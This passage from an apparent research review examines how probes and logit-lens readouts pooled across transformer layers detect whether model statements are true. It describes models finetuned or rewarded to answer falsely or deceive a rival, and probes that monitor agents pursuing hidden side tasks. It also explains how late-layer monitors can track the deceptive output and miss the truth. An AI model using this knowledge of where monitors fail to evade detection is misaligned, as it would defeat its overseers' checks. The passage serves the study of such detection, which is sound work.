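The guarantee is a minimum share of the improvement over the prior that someone who knew every signal would achieve. With five experts, a randomly chosen expert is guaranteed only 20% of that improvement, the plain average 34%, and the stretched average 41%. The stretching factor is a compromise between worst cases. In an example with five normally distributed signals, stretching by 1.53 raises the share from 36% to 52% if the signals are independent, but lowers it from 100% to 72% if they are identical. Someone with good reason to think the layers' signals are nearly identical should therefore use a smaller factor than the one based on the guarantee.

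### Which premises hold for layers

All layers process the same prompt, so none has private evidence. However, the model of Satopää and colleagues depends on the information forecasters use, which can be less than they have. For example, two people may hear the same campaign speech, and one may judge the candidate's chances by its content while the other judges them by watching the audience. Probes on different layers can also use different information, and extremizing is justified only to the extent that they do.

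People make less extreme forecasts because others might know more. Probes don't do this, but calibration has the same effect, because a calibrated probe that detects the truth only weakly must give probabilities close to the base rate. Baron and colleagues' second reason for making a pooled prediction more extreme can therefore apply to probes, provided that different probes miss different information. Their first reason applies only if one averages probabilities, and averaging log-odds largely avoids it.

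The case for extremizing is weaker with the logit lens. Averaging its readouts gives too little weight to the latest updates to the residual stream, and multiplying the average by a factor above one doesn't correct that imbalance. If the last layer reverses the answer but the average still favours the old one, extremizing makes the pooled prediction more confident in the old answer.

Calibration often fails. A layer's activations contain thousands of numbers, and a researcher may have only a few hundred labelled statements. A logistic probe can then separate the training statements perfectly, and without a penalty on large weights, training keeps making its log-odds more extreme. On new statements, the log-odds will be too large. If they are twice what they should be and the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the right factor is half of 1.19, or about 0.6. A penalty on large weights,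 which *HalluTracer* uses, reduces the problem.

Making a pooled prediction more extreme also requires knowing the prior, because it means moving the prediction further from the prior. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, Lichtendahl and colleagues count a 40% forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30% one, although 40% is closer to one half. If 70% of statements are true, the five readouts' average log-odds of 0.56 is below the prior's 0.85. Extremizing by a factor of 2 then lowers the pooled probability from 0.64 to 0.57, whereas with an even prior it would raise it to 0.75. For a probe, the prior is the share of true statements in its training set. The prior is less clear for the logit lens, because a model may give "yes" a higher probability than "no" before it has processed the question.

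### What the factor changes

The table shows the logarithmic pool of the five readouts with different factors and an even prior.

| Factor | Pooled probability | When the factor would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.58 | Log-odds twice too large, error correlation 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.64 | Calibrated readouts, identical errors |
| 1.19 | 0.66 | Calibrated readouts, error correlation 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Calibrated readouts, error correlation about 0.38 |
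| 5 | 0.94 | Calibrated readouts, independent errors |

The last row is the multiplicative pool.

For two-way questions, none of these factors affects the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the statements. Multiplying every pooled log-odds by the same positive factor preserves that order, as does converting the log-odds to probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score also preserves it, so the result holds for any prior that all the statements share.

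The logarithmic pool with equal weights and the multiplicative pool therefore have the same AUROC on such questions, even if one gives a probability of 0.64 and the other 0.94 for the same statement. AUROC alone cannot show which pool is better. *HalluTracer* relies on this equivalence when it reports the average of the probe scores instead of their sum. AUROC is guaranteed to stay the same only when the pooled log-odds of every statement are multiplied by the same factor. Multiplying each layer's log-odds by a different number changes the layers' relative weights, which can change the ranking of statements.

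Extremizing does affect decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. If a researcher accepts statements above 0.9, a pooled probability of 0.64 fails and one of 0.94 passes. With a factor of 5, every statement whose pooled probability was above 0.61 before extremizing passes the 0.9 threshold afterward. At a threshold of 0.5 with an even prior, extremizing changes no decisions, because it never moves a probability across the prior.

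When questions have more than two possible answers, extremizing keeps the order of the answers to each question but can change which question has the more confident top answer. Suppose one question's answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another's have 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Extremizing by a factor of 2 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The top answers then have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.63, so the second question now has the more confident one. Extremizing can therefore change the AUROC when a researcher uses the top probability to predict which answers are correct.

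### Fitting the factor on labelled statements

If labelled statements are available, one can estimate the factor directly. Logistic calibration takes the pooled log-odds x̄ of each statement and fits

log-odds of "true" = a·x̄ + b,

choosing a and b to minimise the average log loss. The slope a is the extremizing factor. The constant b corrects for a different base rate or a general bias towards "true". If 75% of the held-out statements with a pooled probability of 0.64 are true, and b is zero, those statements suggest a factor of about 2. If only 58% are true, they suggest about 0.6. This one number corrects for correlated errors and for overconfident probes together, so there is no need to estimate each separately.

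The factor should be fitted on statements that none of the probes trained on. An overfitted probe separates its own training statements too well, so a factor fitted on them will be too large. *HalluTracer* fits this calibration within the training fold, where its probes are also trained. This does not affect its AUROC as long as the slope is positive, but it is a reason to be careful with its probabilities.

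*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, gives a more general reason for caution: the factor adds a degree of freedom. With few labelled statements, it may partly fit chance. The labelled statements must also resemble the statements of interest, which is hard to achieve when searching for latent knowledge. People can label the cases they understand, where the model is probably truthful, but they want to use the pooled prediction in cases where the model may not be truthful.

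Suppose that on ordinary questions, answers with a pooled probability of 0.8 are right 94% of the time. Calibration then gives a factor of 2, which raises their probability to 0.94. This lowers the log loss by 0.16 (from 0.22 to 0.06) when the answer is right and raises it by 1.22 (from 1.61 to 2.83) when the answer is wrong. The factor therefore lowers the average loss only if such answers are right more than 88% of the time. If the model has learned a common misconception, or someone has finetuned it to answer falsely, they may be right much less often, and the same factor produces confident errors.

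No positive factor can correct a pool that is on the wrong side of the prior, which happens when the layers share a large enough error. Baron and colleagues saw an extreme case in their forecasting data, where the best factor for a single question was negative if the outcome was very surprising. They fitted one factor across all the questions to reflect both surprising and unsurprising outcomes. The equivalent for layers is to include labelled statements on which the model answers falsely when fitting the factor. If the pool often favours the false answer on those statements, the fitted factor will be smaller, which will also make the pool less confident on ordinary questions.

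## What experiments on averaging layers found

The most direct test of averaging over layers is *HalluTracer*, which keeps its probes fixed and varies only which layers are included and how they are weighted. Other experiments average logit-lens readouts or train a network to combine the layers. In these tests, using several layers usually works better than using one, but the advantage is often small, and some of it has other explanations.

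### Equal averages of layer probes

*HalluTracer* reads each layer at the last token of the prompt. At every layer, it fits a logistic probe to the output of each attention head and keeps the head with the highest AUROC on the training data. It repeats this on three random resamples of the training data and averages the resulting log-odds for each layer. The final score is the average over all layers, with equal weights.

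The researchers tested six Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, HaluEval2, TrueFalse and HELM, the prompt contains a statement and the probes predict whether it is true. These benchmarks give 18 conditions, one for each pairing of model and benchmark. On the fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, the probes predict whether the answer the model is about to write will contain a factual error.

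In the 18 conditions, the researchers compared the equal average with the single layer that did best on the training data and with Fisher weights (Σ⁻¹d), which are optimal when the class gaps d and covariances Σ are known exactly. The table shows AUROC on held-out statements, in percent, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Best training layer | Equal average | Fisher weights | Fisher weights from 1/16 of the data |
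|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 77.9 |
| TrueFalse | 96.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| HELM | 84.4 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 83.0 |

The equal average beat the selected layer in every condition, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. This may be partly because the best layer is hard to identify. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, selection gave a different layer for each of the five training sets. But for Llama-3.1-8B on HELM, it gave layer 13 for all five, and the average was still 3.16 points better.

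The single layer is a weak baseline, however, because its probe in Llama-3.1-8B reads only the 128 numbers that one attention head produces, while the residual stream has 4,096. Training the probes on the residual stream instead and averaging those raised the AUROC on HELM by a further 1.8 to 2.3 points in five models, and changed it by at most 0.5 points on the other two benchmarks. The researchers give no single-layer result for the residual stream, so some of the gain on HELM may come from reading more heads rather than more layers.

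Once the average covers all layers, the choice of heads matters little. Using the five best heads in each layer instead of one changed the AUROC by at most 0.1 points, and picking one head per layer at random lowered it by at most 0.7.

In all nine conditions tested, averaging evenly spaced layers worked better as the number of layers rose from two to eight, and averaging all layers did at least as well as averaging eight. Averaging all layers also beat averaging only the first or second half of the network. So early layers are worth including in an average of probes, which are trained to fit each layer's own format, even though logit-lens readouts from those layers are best left out.

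Across all four benchmarks, *HalluTracer* had the highest AUROC of the methods compared in 23 of 24 cases. Its AUROC was 95 to 99% on TrueFalse but only 71 to 81% on TruthfulQA. The comparison between one layer and the average did not include TruthfulQA, so the evidence for averaging comes from judging statements in a prompt, which is easier than predicting the model's own mistakes.

### Why the best weights barely beat equal ones

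Fisher weights and the equal average differed in AUROC by at most 0.72 points, and the equal average scored higher where the difference was largest.

To explain this, *HalluTracer* separates the layer scores into their average and the differences between layers. The signal-to-noise ratio of a score is the gap between its means for true and false statements, divided by its standard deviation within each class. Let R be the highest ratio that any linear weights could achieve, divided by the ratio of the equal average. Then

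R² = χ² + (1 − t)²/(1 − θ).

The three quantities have the following meanings:

- χ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the best combination of the differences, relative to that of the average.
- θ is the share of the average's variance within a class that the differences can predict.
- t is the share of the average's class gap that this same prediction accounts for.

The formula follows from subtracting the predicted part from the average. The remainder has 1 − t of the original gap and 1 − θ of the original variance, so its squared signal-to-noise ratio is (1 − t)²/(1 − θ) times the original. The remainder is uncorrelated with the differences, so their squared ratios add.

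If the differences were noise unrelated to the average, all three quantities would be zero and R would be 1. If the differences contained information uncorrelated with the average, θ and t would be zero and R² would be 1 + χ².

The measured values fit neither case. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval2, χ is 0.72, θ is 0.47 and t is 0.45, so

R² = 0.52 + 0.30/0.53 = 1.09,

and R is 1.04. The differences alone have 72% of the average's signal-to-noise ratio, so they are far from pure noise. They add little because they mostly repeat what the average already contains. With t at zero and the other two values unchanged, R would be 1.55. Across the 18 conditions, R was between 1.02 and 1.12 on the training data.

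The measurement account of layer disagreement is therefore too simple for these probes, because the layers differ by more than random error. Such values could arise if the layers all responded to the same signal, some more strongly than others. The gap between a strong layer and a weak one would then rise and fall with the average, so it would add no new information about the statement.

Methods that subtract or extrapolate layers depend on the trend across layers. The researchers fitted a straight line through each statement's layer scores and compared the slope's signal-to-noise ratio with that of the average score. The slope's ratio was 82 to 102% of the average's on TrueFalse, 49 to 71% on HaluEval2, and 10 to 21% on HELM. These are results for probe scores, not the output probabilities that DoLa uses, but they suggest that a trend that is informative on one kind of statement can be nearly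 useless on another.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have known for decades that weighting forecasts equally is hard to beat. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson named this puzzle in 2004, after simple combinations of forecasts had repeatedly outperformed sophisticated ones. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that the equal average still often outperforms more complex methods.

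Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. A calculation with two unbiased forecasts shows how this works. If one forecast has weight w and the other 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

lowest possible variance + (w − w\*)² × D,

where w\* is the best weight and D is the variance of the difference between the forecasts. If w\* is 0.6, equal weights add 0.01 × D to the variance. If an estimate of w\* is typically off by 0.15, the estimated weights add 0.0225 × D, so equal weights do better. Estimated weights are worth using only if their typical error is smaller than the distance between the best weights and equal ones.

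Other explanations are compatible with this one. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) shows that estimated weights can make a combination biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also mentions a proposal that forecasts are often weak, which makes the best weights nearly equal. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that variability in the underlying forecasting models can hide even large effects of the weights, so a test that finds no difference between two sets of weights may have missed one.

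Fitted layer weights have the same difficulty. For 32 layers, Fisher weights require estimates of 528 variances and covariances. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval2, the smaller class had roughly 1,300 training statements. Refitting the weights on a sixteenth of the data, which left about 80 statements in that class, lowered the AUROC to 4.0 points below that of the equal average.

Across the 18 conditions, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 9.2 points. It was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on HELM, where 64 layers require 2,080 estimates. On HaluEval2 and HELM, the fitted weights did worse on average than the best single layer chosen with all the data. The probes still used the full training data, so the whole loss came from the weights. Someone with so few labelled statements would also have worse probes.

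Shrinkage reduces the damage by pulling the estimated covariances towards zero and the variances towards a common value. With the best amount of shrinkage, weights fitted on a sixteenth of the data beat the equal average by 0.01 to 0.58 points. With all the data, the gain was 0.24 points on average and 0.79 at most. These gains are optimistic because the researchers chose the amount of shrinkage using the test statements. With little data, the best choice was often close to ignoring the correlations. Smith and Wallis also support ignoring correlations between forecast errors when estimating weights. The negative weights that are sometimes optimal in theory are therefore hard to exploit in practice.

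Giving a classifier more elaborate inputs helped no more than fitting weights did. Classifiers that used a few summary statistics, such as the slope and range of the layer scores, improved the AUROC by at most 0.6 points. A classifier given every layer score, the changes between neighbouring layers and some summary statistics did up to 1.0 point worse than the plain average.

*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) finds that weighting forecasts equally does well on average, but that nothing limits how badly it can do in a single case. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its recent error did better on average and in the worst case, although the resulting weights were nearly equal most of the time. An equal average over layers could do badly when it includes a group of very poor readouts, such as early logit-lens predictions, because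 they count as much as the good ones.

### Medians, probabilities and rescaled scores

For truth probes, the type of average hardly affects the ranking of statements. In nine conditions, replacing the mean of the log-odds with the median, or with a trimmed mean that drops the most extreme layers, changed the AUROC by at most 0.3 points. The median never did better than the mean.

Across the 18 conditions, using the linear pool instead of the logarithmic one changed the AUROC by between −0.36 and +0.15 points. These changes are smaller than the axioms and the veto problem would suggest. The two rules differ most when some readouts are near zero or one, and the penalty on large weights makes such readouts less common in these probes. The two pools may still differ in calibration.

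Rescaling the layers, by dividing each layer's log-odds by their standard deviation before averaging, had a larger effect. The AUROC fell by up to 1.14 points and never rose by more than 0.18. Calibration probably explains this. A calibrated layer's log-odds vary more the better it separates true from false statements, so a plain average already gives good layers more influence, and rescaling removes that advantage.

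### How many independent layers the average is worth

The estimates below of the effective number of layers are calculated from figures reported in *HalluTracer*, which does not report that number itself.

They rely on the paper's random-intercept model, the simplified model mentioned earlier. Let A be the variance of the offset that all layers share and B the variance of each layer's independent noise. The correlation between two layers given the truth is then A/(A + B). The paper reports an offset penalty γ, which for m layers is

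γ = √(1 + mA/B).

Solving for A/B gives (γ² − 1)/m, and the effective number of layers becomes

m / (1 + (m − 1)r) = 1 + (m − 1)/γ².

For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval2, γ is 6.86 and m is 32. The ratio A/B is therefore 1.44, the correlation is 0.59 and the effective number is 1.66. The same calculation for all six models gives these ranges:

| Benchmark | Correlation between layers, given the truth | Effective number of layers |
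|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.54–0.64 | 1.5–1.8 |
| HELM | 0.49–0.58 | 1.7–2.0 |
| TrueFalse | 0.37–0.48 | 2.0–2.6 |

The 28 to 64 layers are equivalent to about two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.59, eight layers would be equivalent to 1.56 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1.69. This is consistent with the small improvement from eight layers to all of them. If the five readouts from the earlier examples had the same correlation and were calibrated, their pooled probability would be 0.70.

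The effective number compares the average with a typical layer. The gain over the best layer is smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval2, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1.415 for the average and 1.335 for the selected layer. The ratio of their squares is 1.12, so averaging all 32 layers is equivalent to having about 1.12 independent copies of the best layer.

The random-intercept model is an approximation. If the noise were independent from layer to layer, the slope across layers in this condition should have had 1.04 times the average's signal-to-noise ratio. The measured figure was 0.49, which suggests that neighbouring layers share some of their noise. The estimate of 1.7 is less sensitive to this than the slope, because it depends mainly on the average correlation over all pairs of layers, not on which pairs are most alike.

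### Averaging a model's confidence in its own answer

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, use logit-lens readouts instead of probes. Their method, EAGLE, has a model answer a question and then rate from 0 to 9 how likely its answer is to be correct. EAGLE applies the output map to each of the last several layers at the position where the rating will appear. It then averages the logits, which is a logarithmic pool with equal weights, restricts the result to the ten digits, and takes the expected score as the model's confidence.

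The main measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Llama3 8B had an error of 1.7 points with EAGLE and 15.5 with the best of four other methods. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved much less, from 60.6% with the best other method to 61.5% with EAGLE.

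Xiao and colleagues then varied the parts of the method. The table shows the calibration error for Llama3 8B, in points.

| Layers and rule | Confidence score | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Most likely digit | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| Last layer only | Expected score | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Several layers, probabilities averaged | Most likely digit | 23.1 | 25.4 |
| Several layers, probabilities averaged | Expected score | 63.5 | 58.2 |
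| Several layers, logits averaged | Most likely digit | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Several layers, logits averaged | Expected score | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The difference between 1.7 and 63.5 is weaker evidence for the logarithmic pool over the linear one than it appears, because 63.5 is close to the model's accuracy. Llama3 8B answers about 71% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so a method that always gave a confidence near zero would have a calibration error of about 71 points. Qwen2.5 7B shows the same pattern, with an accuracy of 67.5% and an error of 64.1.

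The likely cause is a missing normalisation step. The lens spreads each layer's probability over the whole vocabulary, and layers before the last may give the ten digits very little of it. In that case, the digits' averaged probabilities add up to much less than one, and without rescaling the expected score is close to zero even when the model would rate its answer highly. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled, so this is an inference from their numbers.

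The other rows support the inference. When the score is the most likely digit, the calibration errors are roughly what they would be if the model nearly always chose 9. If 9 is the most likely digit and the ten probabilities sum to one, the expected score is at least 3, a confidence of one third. Underconfidence could then produce an error of at most about 38 points on TriviaQA, well below 63.5. A fair comparison would restrict every layer to the ten digits before averaging, as in the earlier example with yes and no.

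The gain over the last layer, from 18.8 to 1.7, is more credible, but it may come only from reducing overconfidence. Suppose the log-odds of a score of 9 against a score of 0 are 1, 2, 3 and 6 in the last four layers. Their average is 3, so the probability of 9 falls from 99.8% to 95%, even though every layer favours 9. Temperature scaling, which divides the last layer's logits by a constant, can also reduce confidence without using inner layers, but the experiments do not compare averaging with it. Choosing the number of layers to average by using questions with known answers can also work like tuning a temperature.

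A method can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, EAGLE's calibration error with Llama3 8B was 0.4 points, but its AUROC was 55.1%, barely better than guessing. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would result in a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 50%. The comparison of EAGLE's parts includes only calibration error, so it cannot show whether averaging layers helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

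Some of that ability seems to come from the ten-point scale. When the researchers asked Llama3 8B for a score of 0 or 1 instead, the AUROC on GSM8K fell from 68.3% to 61.0%. An older method that uses only the final output to judge whether the answer is true reached 67.5%, but it words the question differently, so the comparison is imperfect.

EAGLE's scores contain some useful information. Choosing the highest-scoring of five sampled answers raised Llama3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 71.3% to 74.8%. However, the baseline was the first sampled answer, and choosing by the last layer's score was not tested.

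### Training a network on all layers

Chételat and colleagues trained their network, which combines the states of all layers, on Llama3 70B, an 80-layer model. The network was 0.2 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the model itself on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They also trained separate networks on only the last layer's state and on the states of the last ten layers, so comparing them shows how much the inner layers contribute. The table gives accuracy in percent.

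| Benchmark | Model's own answer | Last layer's state | Last ten layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 36.5 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 64.3 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 66.6 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 82.2 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 87.2 |

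On average, the network with all layers was 3.4 points more accurate than the model. Training on the last layer alone accounted for 2.1 of those points, and the other layers added 1.4. Nearly all of that 1.4 came from layers before the last ten, since the network with the last ten layers was hardly better than the one with only the last layer. In *HalluTracer*, too, a wide spread of layers did better than either half of the network.

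Chételat and colleagues suggest that a single state has too little room for everything the layers compute. Across all layers, the attention heads of Llama3 70B produce 655,360 numbers per token and write them into a residual stream that holds only 8,192 numbers, so some contributions must overlap. The original prompt may still be recoverable in principle from the final state, but the overwritten parts may be easier for a small network to read at the layer where they first appear.

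It is less clear that the network recovers knowledge the model already had. It trained on tens of thousands of questions from each benchmark, including more than 68,000 algebra problems for AQuA, where the gain was largest. Chételat and colleagues suggest that it may learn skills the model lacks. They also did not compare it with an equal average of layer probes, so the results do not show that a learned combination is better than a simple average.

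### Tests outside the training distribution

The three methods so far were tested only on data similar to what they were trained or tuned on. *HalluTracer* trained and tested its probes on different parts of the same benchmark, as did Chételat and colleagues with their networks. EAGLE trains no probe, but its settings were tuned on other questions from the same datasets. None of these experiments used models trained to answer falsely.

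*HalluTracer* warns that its probes may change with the topic, model or dataset, and that they can pick up features that merely correlate with the labels. The layer that training most often selected for Llama-3.1-8B was 28 on HaluEval2, 21 on TrueFalse and 13 on HELM. This suggests that a single layer chosen on one benchmark would often be the wrong choice for another, a problem that an equal average avoids because it doesn't require choosing a layer. *HalluTracer* did not test whether the average transfers better between datasets.

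An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations, usually from one layer at a time. In preliminary tests with Qwen3-4B, oracles that received three layers at once were about 7 percentage points more accurate than single-layer oracles on seven kinds of question absent from their training. With six layers, the gain was up to 11 points, and accuracy reached 76.4%. The extra layers made little difference on familiar tasks.

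The largest gains were in recognising whether a text was in English and whether a sentence referred to one person. Early layers may represent such features best, so an oracle reading one well-chosen early layer might do as well. The experiments did not test this, or whether the oracles combined several layers or relied mostly on one. None of the tasks was about what the model knows but does not say.

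Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested lie-detecting probes much further from their training data. They trained the probes on about 163,000 transcripts, mostly short artificial conversations, with equal numbers of honest and false replies. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents carrying out long tasks with software tools. Some agents were instructed to pursue a second task that the user had not asked for, and the probes had to detect the steps the agents took toward that task.

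All the probes used activations from the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, but combined them differently. Two designs averaged the probabilities from probes trained separately on each layer, which is a linear pool. One of these used linear probes and the other small neural networks. The third, the axial probe, was a small transformer that could relate activations across layers and tokens. The fourth joined the activations of all six layers at each token and then computed statistics over the tokens.

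On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the AUROCs of the four designs were within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, the averaged linear probes reached 0.89 and the averaged neural networks 0.94, while the axial probe and the fourth design both reached 0.98.

On Kimi K3, changing from linear probes to neural networks closed 0.05 of the 0.09 gap, even though both average the layers in the same way, so averaging alone does not explain the gap. The remaining 0.04 may come from the tokens, because the averaged probes read one token while the other two designs read the whole final exchange. The number of parameters does not explain it, since the averaged neural networks have more (11.0 million) than the axial probe (8.1 million). Separating the effects of layers and tokens would require an axial probe that reads one token, or averaged probes that read many. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave all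 four designs six layers, so their comparison does not measure how much six layers improve on one.

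## When some layers follow the output instead of the truth

Most of the averaging experiments used models that nobody had trained or told to answer falsely. When a model answers falsely even though its activations contain the true answer, some layer readouts may be output-tracking, meaning they follow what the model is about to say instead of what is true. These readouts are as accurate as the others while the model answers truthfully, so you can't identify them from truthful answers. When the model answers falsely, they all go wrong at once, which can make the averaged answer false too.

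### Models that give Bob wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the first large test of this problem. They finetuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and applies a faulty rule if it contains Bob. One of Bob's rules places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. Another accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so 78 counts as the sum of 23 and 45. The mistakes are meant to be plausible, so Bob's answer is sometimes right.

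The researchers trained probes on every layer using only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check only simple answers and the model is truthful when they check.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth on Bob's questions, but in later layers some of them matched Bob's answers instead. The best method compared the model's states after each of the two possible answers and reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, and one trained and tested on Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the training questions were not limited to easy ones.

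Results varied considerably around the average. The same method recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere questions but only 40% on a set of science questions. For Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts lowered the method's average only from 87% to 83%, but it lowered the average of a similar method, based on the difference between average activations, from 87% to 71%.

The last layer still represented the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts with the correct labels, it scored 0.862 at that layer, almost the same as on Alice's prompts. The late-layer probes trained on Alice's questions went wrong because nothing in their training distinguished the correct answer from the answer the model was about to give.

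### The Earliest Informative Layer rule

Mallen and colleagues used one layer at a time and needed a way to choose it without looking at Bob's questions. They call a layer informative if

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC of any layer − 0.5),

where AUROC(l) is the score of layer l's probe on held-out questions of the kind it trained on. Their Earliest Informative Layer rule selects the first layer that meets this condition. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88, and the rule takes the earliest layer with at least 0.88, even if twenty later ones score slightly higher. If no layer qualifies, it takes the middle one.

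An early layer is preferable because probes that track the truth and probes that track the output score equally well on Alice's questions. Depth is the only other clue for telling them apart, and it was the later layers that sometimes copied the output. An average over all layers would include them. Mallen and colleagues did not test averaging, so their results justify choosing an early layer but don't show how much worse an average would have done.

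Wang's criterion for choosing a layer also tends to favor earlier layers, because it picks the layer at the first clear peak in the activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. But Wang tested it on ordinary false answers, not on models trained to answer falsely.

A layer can also be unreliable because it is too early in the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, a direction whose sign flips on negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that separates true from false the same way in both kinds of sentence. If all the training statements are affirmative, such a layer can pass the threshold and then classify negated statements in reverse. The rule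 is safer when the training set contains both affirmative and negated statements.

### Why a perfect score does not identify a truth probe

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the same ambiguity in a simpler game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one. An AUROC far below 0.5 for the truth therefore means a high AUROC for the prescribed answer.

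Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it deceived the rival every time. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, an almost perfect reversal. The true bit was clearly still there, because probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 at the same layer. Those probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating truth from output may not explain the whole improvement. Training on both kinds of trial is a better remedy than dropping late layers when labelled deceptive examples are available, but someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying probably won't have them.

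Probes on the same layer can also differ in whether they track the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two final-layer probes whose training data differed only in the wording of the system prompt. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. Testing the probes only on truthful answers could not have revealed this difference.

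In the main game, ally-trained probes at earlier layers also reached 1.000 on rival trials, so selecting an early layer would have worked. But the bit appears in the prompt, and an early layer may just hold a copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial were at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 at later layers. In a smaller repeat, ally-trained probes scored between 0.374 and 0.551 on rival trials at every layer sampled, so there was no good layer to select. Gemma played this version less reliably, deceiving the rival only 54.5% of the time, so it is weaker evidence than the main game.

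Middle layers also carry information about the output. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False". The probes were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, whichever instructions the model had received. A probe on a middle layer can therefore track either the truth or the output, depending on its training data.

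### Models that copy false examples

Lens readouts can show the same pattern without any finetuning. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before the real question. In some prompts, the examples were consistently mislabeled, such as "sport" for every vegetable. Under the logit lens, early layers were about equally accurate with correct and false examples. The two accuracies diverged at what the paper calls a critical layer, which was between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J on nearly all the datasets. After that point, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones.

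The table shows what happened when the researchers removed the late layers altogether. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over 14 datasets.

| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
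| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

For GPT-J, stopping early recovered about ten of the 28 accuracy points lost to false examples, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with correct ones. The gain for GPT-NeoX is within the margin of error. Attention heads that attend to earlier examples and copy their labels caused most of the loss from false examples. Removing only GPT-J's late attention heads raised its accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late feed-forward networks left it at 38.0%.

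In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the last layers moved the answer away from the prompt and back to what the model had learned in training, but here they moved it towards the prompt. So one can't infer the direction of a change just from knowing that the late layers made it.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found the same late decline in newer Llama models and proposed an early-stopping rule with a guarantee. The model answers from the first layer whose top answer has a probability above a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model answers as if it had never seen the examples. They set the threshold on labelled data so that, with high probability, the examples raise the average loss by no more than a chosen amount. The guarantee holds only for new questions drawn from the same mixture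 of good and bad prompts as the labelled data.

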